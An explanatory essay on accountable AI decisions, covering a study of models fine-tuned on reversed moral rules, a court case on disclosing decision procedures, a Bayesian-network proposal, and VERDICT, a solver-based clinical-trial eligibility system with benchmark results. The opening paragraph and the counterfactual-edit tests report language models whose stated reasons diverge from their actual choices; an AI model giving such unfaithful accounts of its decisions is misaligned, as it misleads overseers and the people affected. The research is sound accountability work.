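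Researchers trained three open models on everyday moral rules or on reversed, norm-breaking versions of them, then gave the models dilemmas such as whether a personal assistant should reveal a secret that its user was hiding from a partner. Training on the reversed rules shifted the models' usual justifications from safety towards self-interest, although instructions in the system prompt could override this shift. The experiment supports using stated reasons to study the effects of training, but it does not show that those reasons caused the models' choices. The paper reports that the models' stated reasons and choices diverged systematically.

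Judging reasons as offered works better for finding fault with a system than for clearing it. If a lender's model outputs an explanation that an applicant was rejected because she is a woman, the lender must account for that, whether or not it was the true cause. But a lawful reason does not show that the decision was lawful. The information CK received would have seemed acceptable if the courts had judged it only as offered, yet it did not match what the company had done. The Court's demand for the procedure "actually applied" is therefore the better standard for an individual decision.

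### Making the procedure itself inspectable

Others think that explanations added after a decision can't support accountability at all. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) builds on a 2019 argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that such explanations are unstable and often unfaithful, and that they offer no formal guarantee of accountability. Leonelli adds that someone who challenges a SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model. Even an accurate list of influential inputs would not show whether the reasoning was defensible.

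These objections are strong against attribution maps but weaker against tests that change the input. When an auditor reruns a lender's model with a different address, the result comes from the model itself, so the applicant can use it to challenge the decision directly. Stated standards partly answer the objection about defensibility. Tests usually can't guarantee that the model will apply the same rules to every future applicant, whereas an inspectable procedure can, at least for the part of the decision it controls.

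Leonelli doubts that institutions can just replace language models with simpler ones, and proposes leaving the inference to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, which experts write and approve in advance. For a benefit claim, the variables would include employment, income, residency and past contributions. A language model reads the claim and proposes a value for each variable. The network calculates the probabilities and sends inconsistent values back to be rechecked, and a language model then puts the result into words. The claimant can challenge a particular variable or link. Leonelli presents this as a conceptual design and acknowledges that the problem of translating ordinary language into the network's variables is unsolved.

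CK's case shows that an inspectable procedure isn't enough either. If the company really combined a few equally weighted values, its method was about as simple as such methods get, but she still couldn't examine it because the company would not disclose it.

### VERDICT: a solver decides who can join a clinical trial

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a working system of this general kind that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. Unlike Steerling-8B, which puts a readable module inside a language model, VERDICT makes the final decision outside the language model.

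A language model first turns the trial's requirements into a logical formula of small conditions, then looks in the patient's record for evidence about each one. If the record contains no answer, the system applies a stated policy for missing information. If no policy supplies a value, the condition stays unresolved.

| Requirement | Patient's record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 or over | 54 | Observed |
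| Stage IV cancer | Stage III | Observed |
| No previous gene therapy | Not mentioned; the policy is to assume none | Imputed |
| Kidney function of at least 60 | Not mentioned; no policy applies | Unresolved |

A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together, then makes the decision:

eligible if (trial requirements) and (known or imputed patient values) can all be true

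Here they can't, because the trial requires stage IV and the patient has stage III. The solver then searches for the fewest patient values that would have to change to reverse the decision. The paper calls these pivotal conditions, and in this case the only one is the cancer stage. If the cancer progressed to stage IV, the patient would become eligible, on the stated assumption that kidney function is at least 60. Finally, a language model writes up the decision, its evidence, the assumptions and the pivotal conditions for a clinician.

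This gives the patient the kind of information the Court said could explain a credit profile, but it has a similar gap. "Smallest" refers to the number of changes, so changing a patient's age counts the same as repeating a blood test. When several equally small sets of changes would reverse the decision, the procedure needs to report only one of them.

### What the solver improves

The researchers tested VERDICT on 363 patient-trial pairs from a public benchmark, using three language models. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The middle column is for the best system in which a language model made the decision itself.

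| Language model | VERDICT | Best system without a solver | Another system with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 | 0.470 |

The last column suggests that adding a solver alone doesn't improve accuracy. The researchers credit VERDICT's lead to the way it separates requirements, evidence and missing information. On a second benchmark of 552 pairs, VERDICT also came first with each of three models, though its lead with GPT-4.1 was only 0.900 to 0.884. That benchmark's labels are less reliable because a panel of language models produced them and a clinician checked only a sample.

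The systems without a solver were poor at following policies for missing information. With the policies in the prompt, they reached the required decision in only 65% to 68% of cases. This rose to between 71% and 81% when a separate step first applied the policy to each missing value. VERDICT's solver always follows the policies if the earlier steps have classified the conditions and filled in the values correctly.

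The researchers also tested whether the reasons a system gave for rejecting a patient affected its decision. They edited the record so that those reasons no longer applied, then ran the system again. The systems without a solver changed from rejection to acceptance in 27% to 65% of cases. These rates may be somewhat too low, because a clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the edits valid.

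The paper proves a rate of 100% for VERDICT, but the proof starts from the formal version of the case. The other systems' rates come from edited text, so they include errors in editing and reading. If someone edited the actual record, VERDICT might not change its decision, because the language model could misread the new version.

A clinician also compared VERDICT's written explanations with those of two other systems, on 16 cases each. Against the first system, the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations in 13 cases and judged three as ties. Against the second, the clinician preferred VERDICT's in 11 cases and the other system's in three, with two ties. The results are encouraging, but they reflect one person's judgment of a few cases.

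### Which errors remain

With GPT-5 mini, VERDICT disagreed with the benchmark on 59 of the 363 pairs. The researchers traced each disagreement to a cause.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missing information that the benchmark appears to treat differently | 31 |
| The benchmark judged relevance more broadly than strict eligibility | 14 |
| The language model misinterpreted the text | 10 |
| VERDICT enforced requirements that a patient's record can't settle | 3 |
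| The trial description was incomplete | 1 |

None of these is a mistake in the solver's logic. The largest group comes from choosing what to assume when a record is missing information, and no solver can determine the right choice. If a record does not mention a previous treatment, a hospital has to decide whether to assume that the patient never had it. VERDICT shows that assumption, so a clinician can reject it.

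The ten misinterpretations are harder to guard against. The solver can derive a valid conclusion from a wrong fact, and the researchers warn that its formal output may look authoritative despite a subtle error. Each condition links to the trial's text, and each observed value comes with evidence from the patient's record, so a reviewer can find the mistake without knowing why the language model made it, but only by checking these sources. The test records were also synthetic, and real hospital notes are likely to contain more gaps and contradictions.

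VERDICT also benefits from only having to apply existing criteria, because a trial's organisers publish the rules for who may take part. A lender that wants to predict who will repay has no such list, so it would first have to choose and defend its own criteria.
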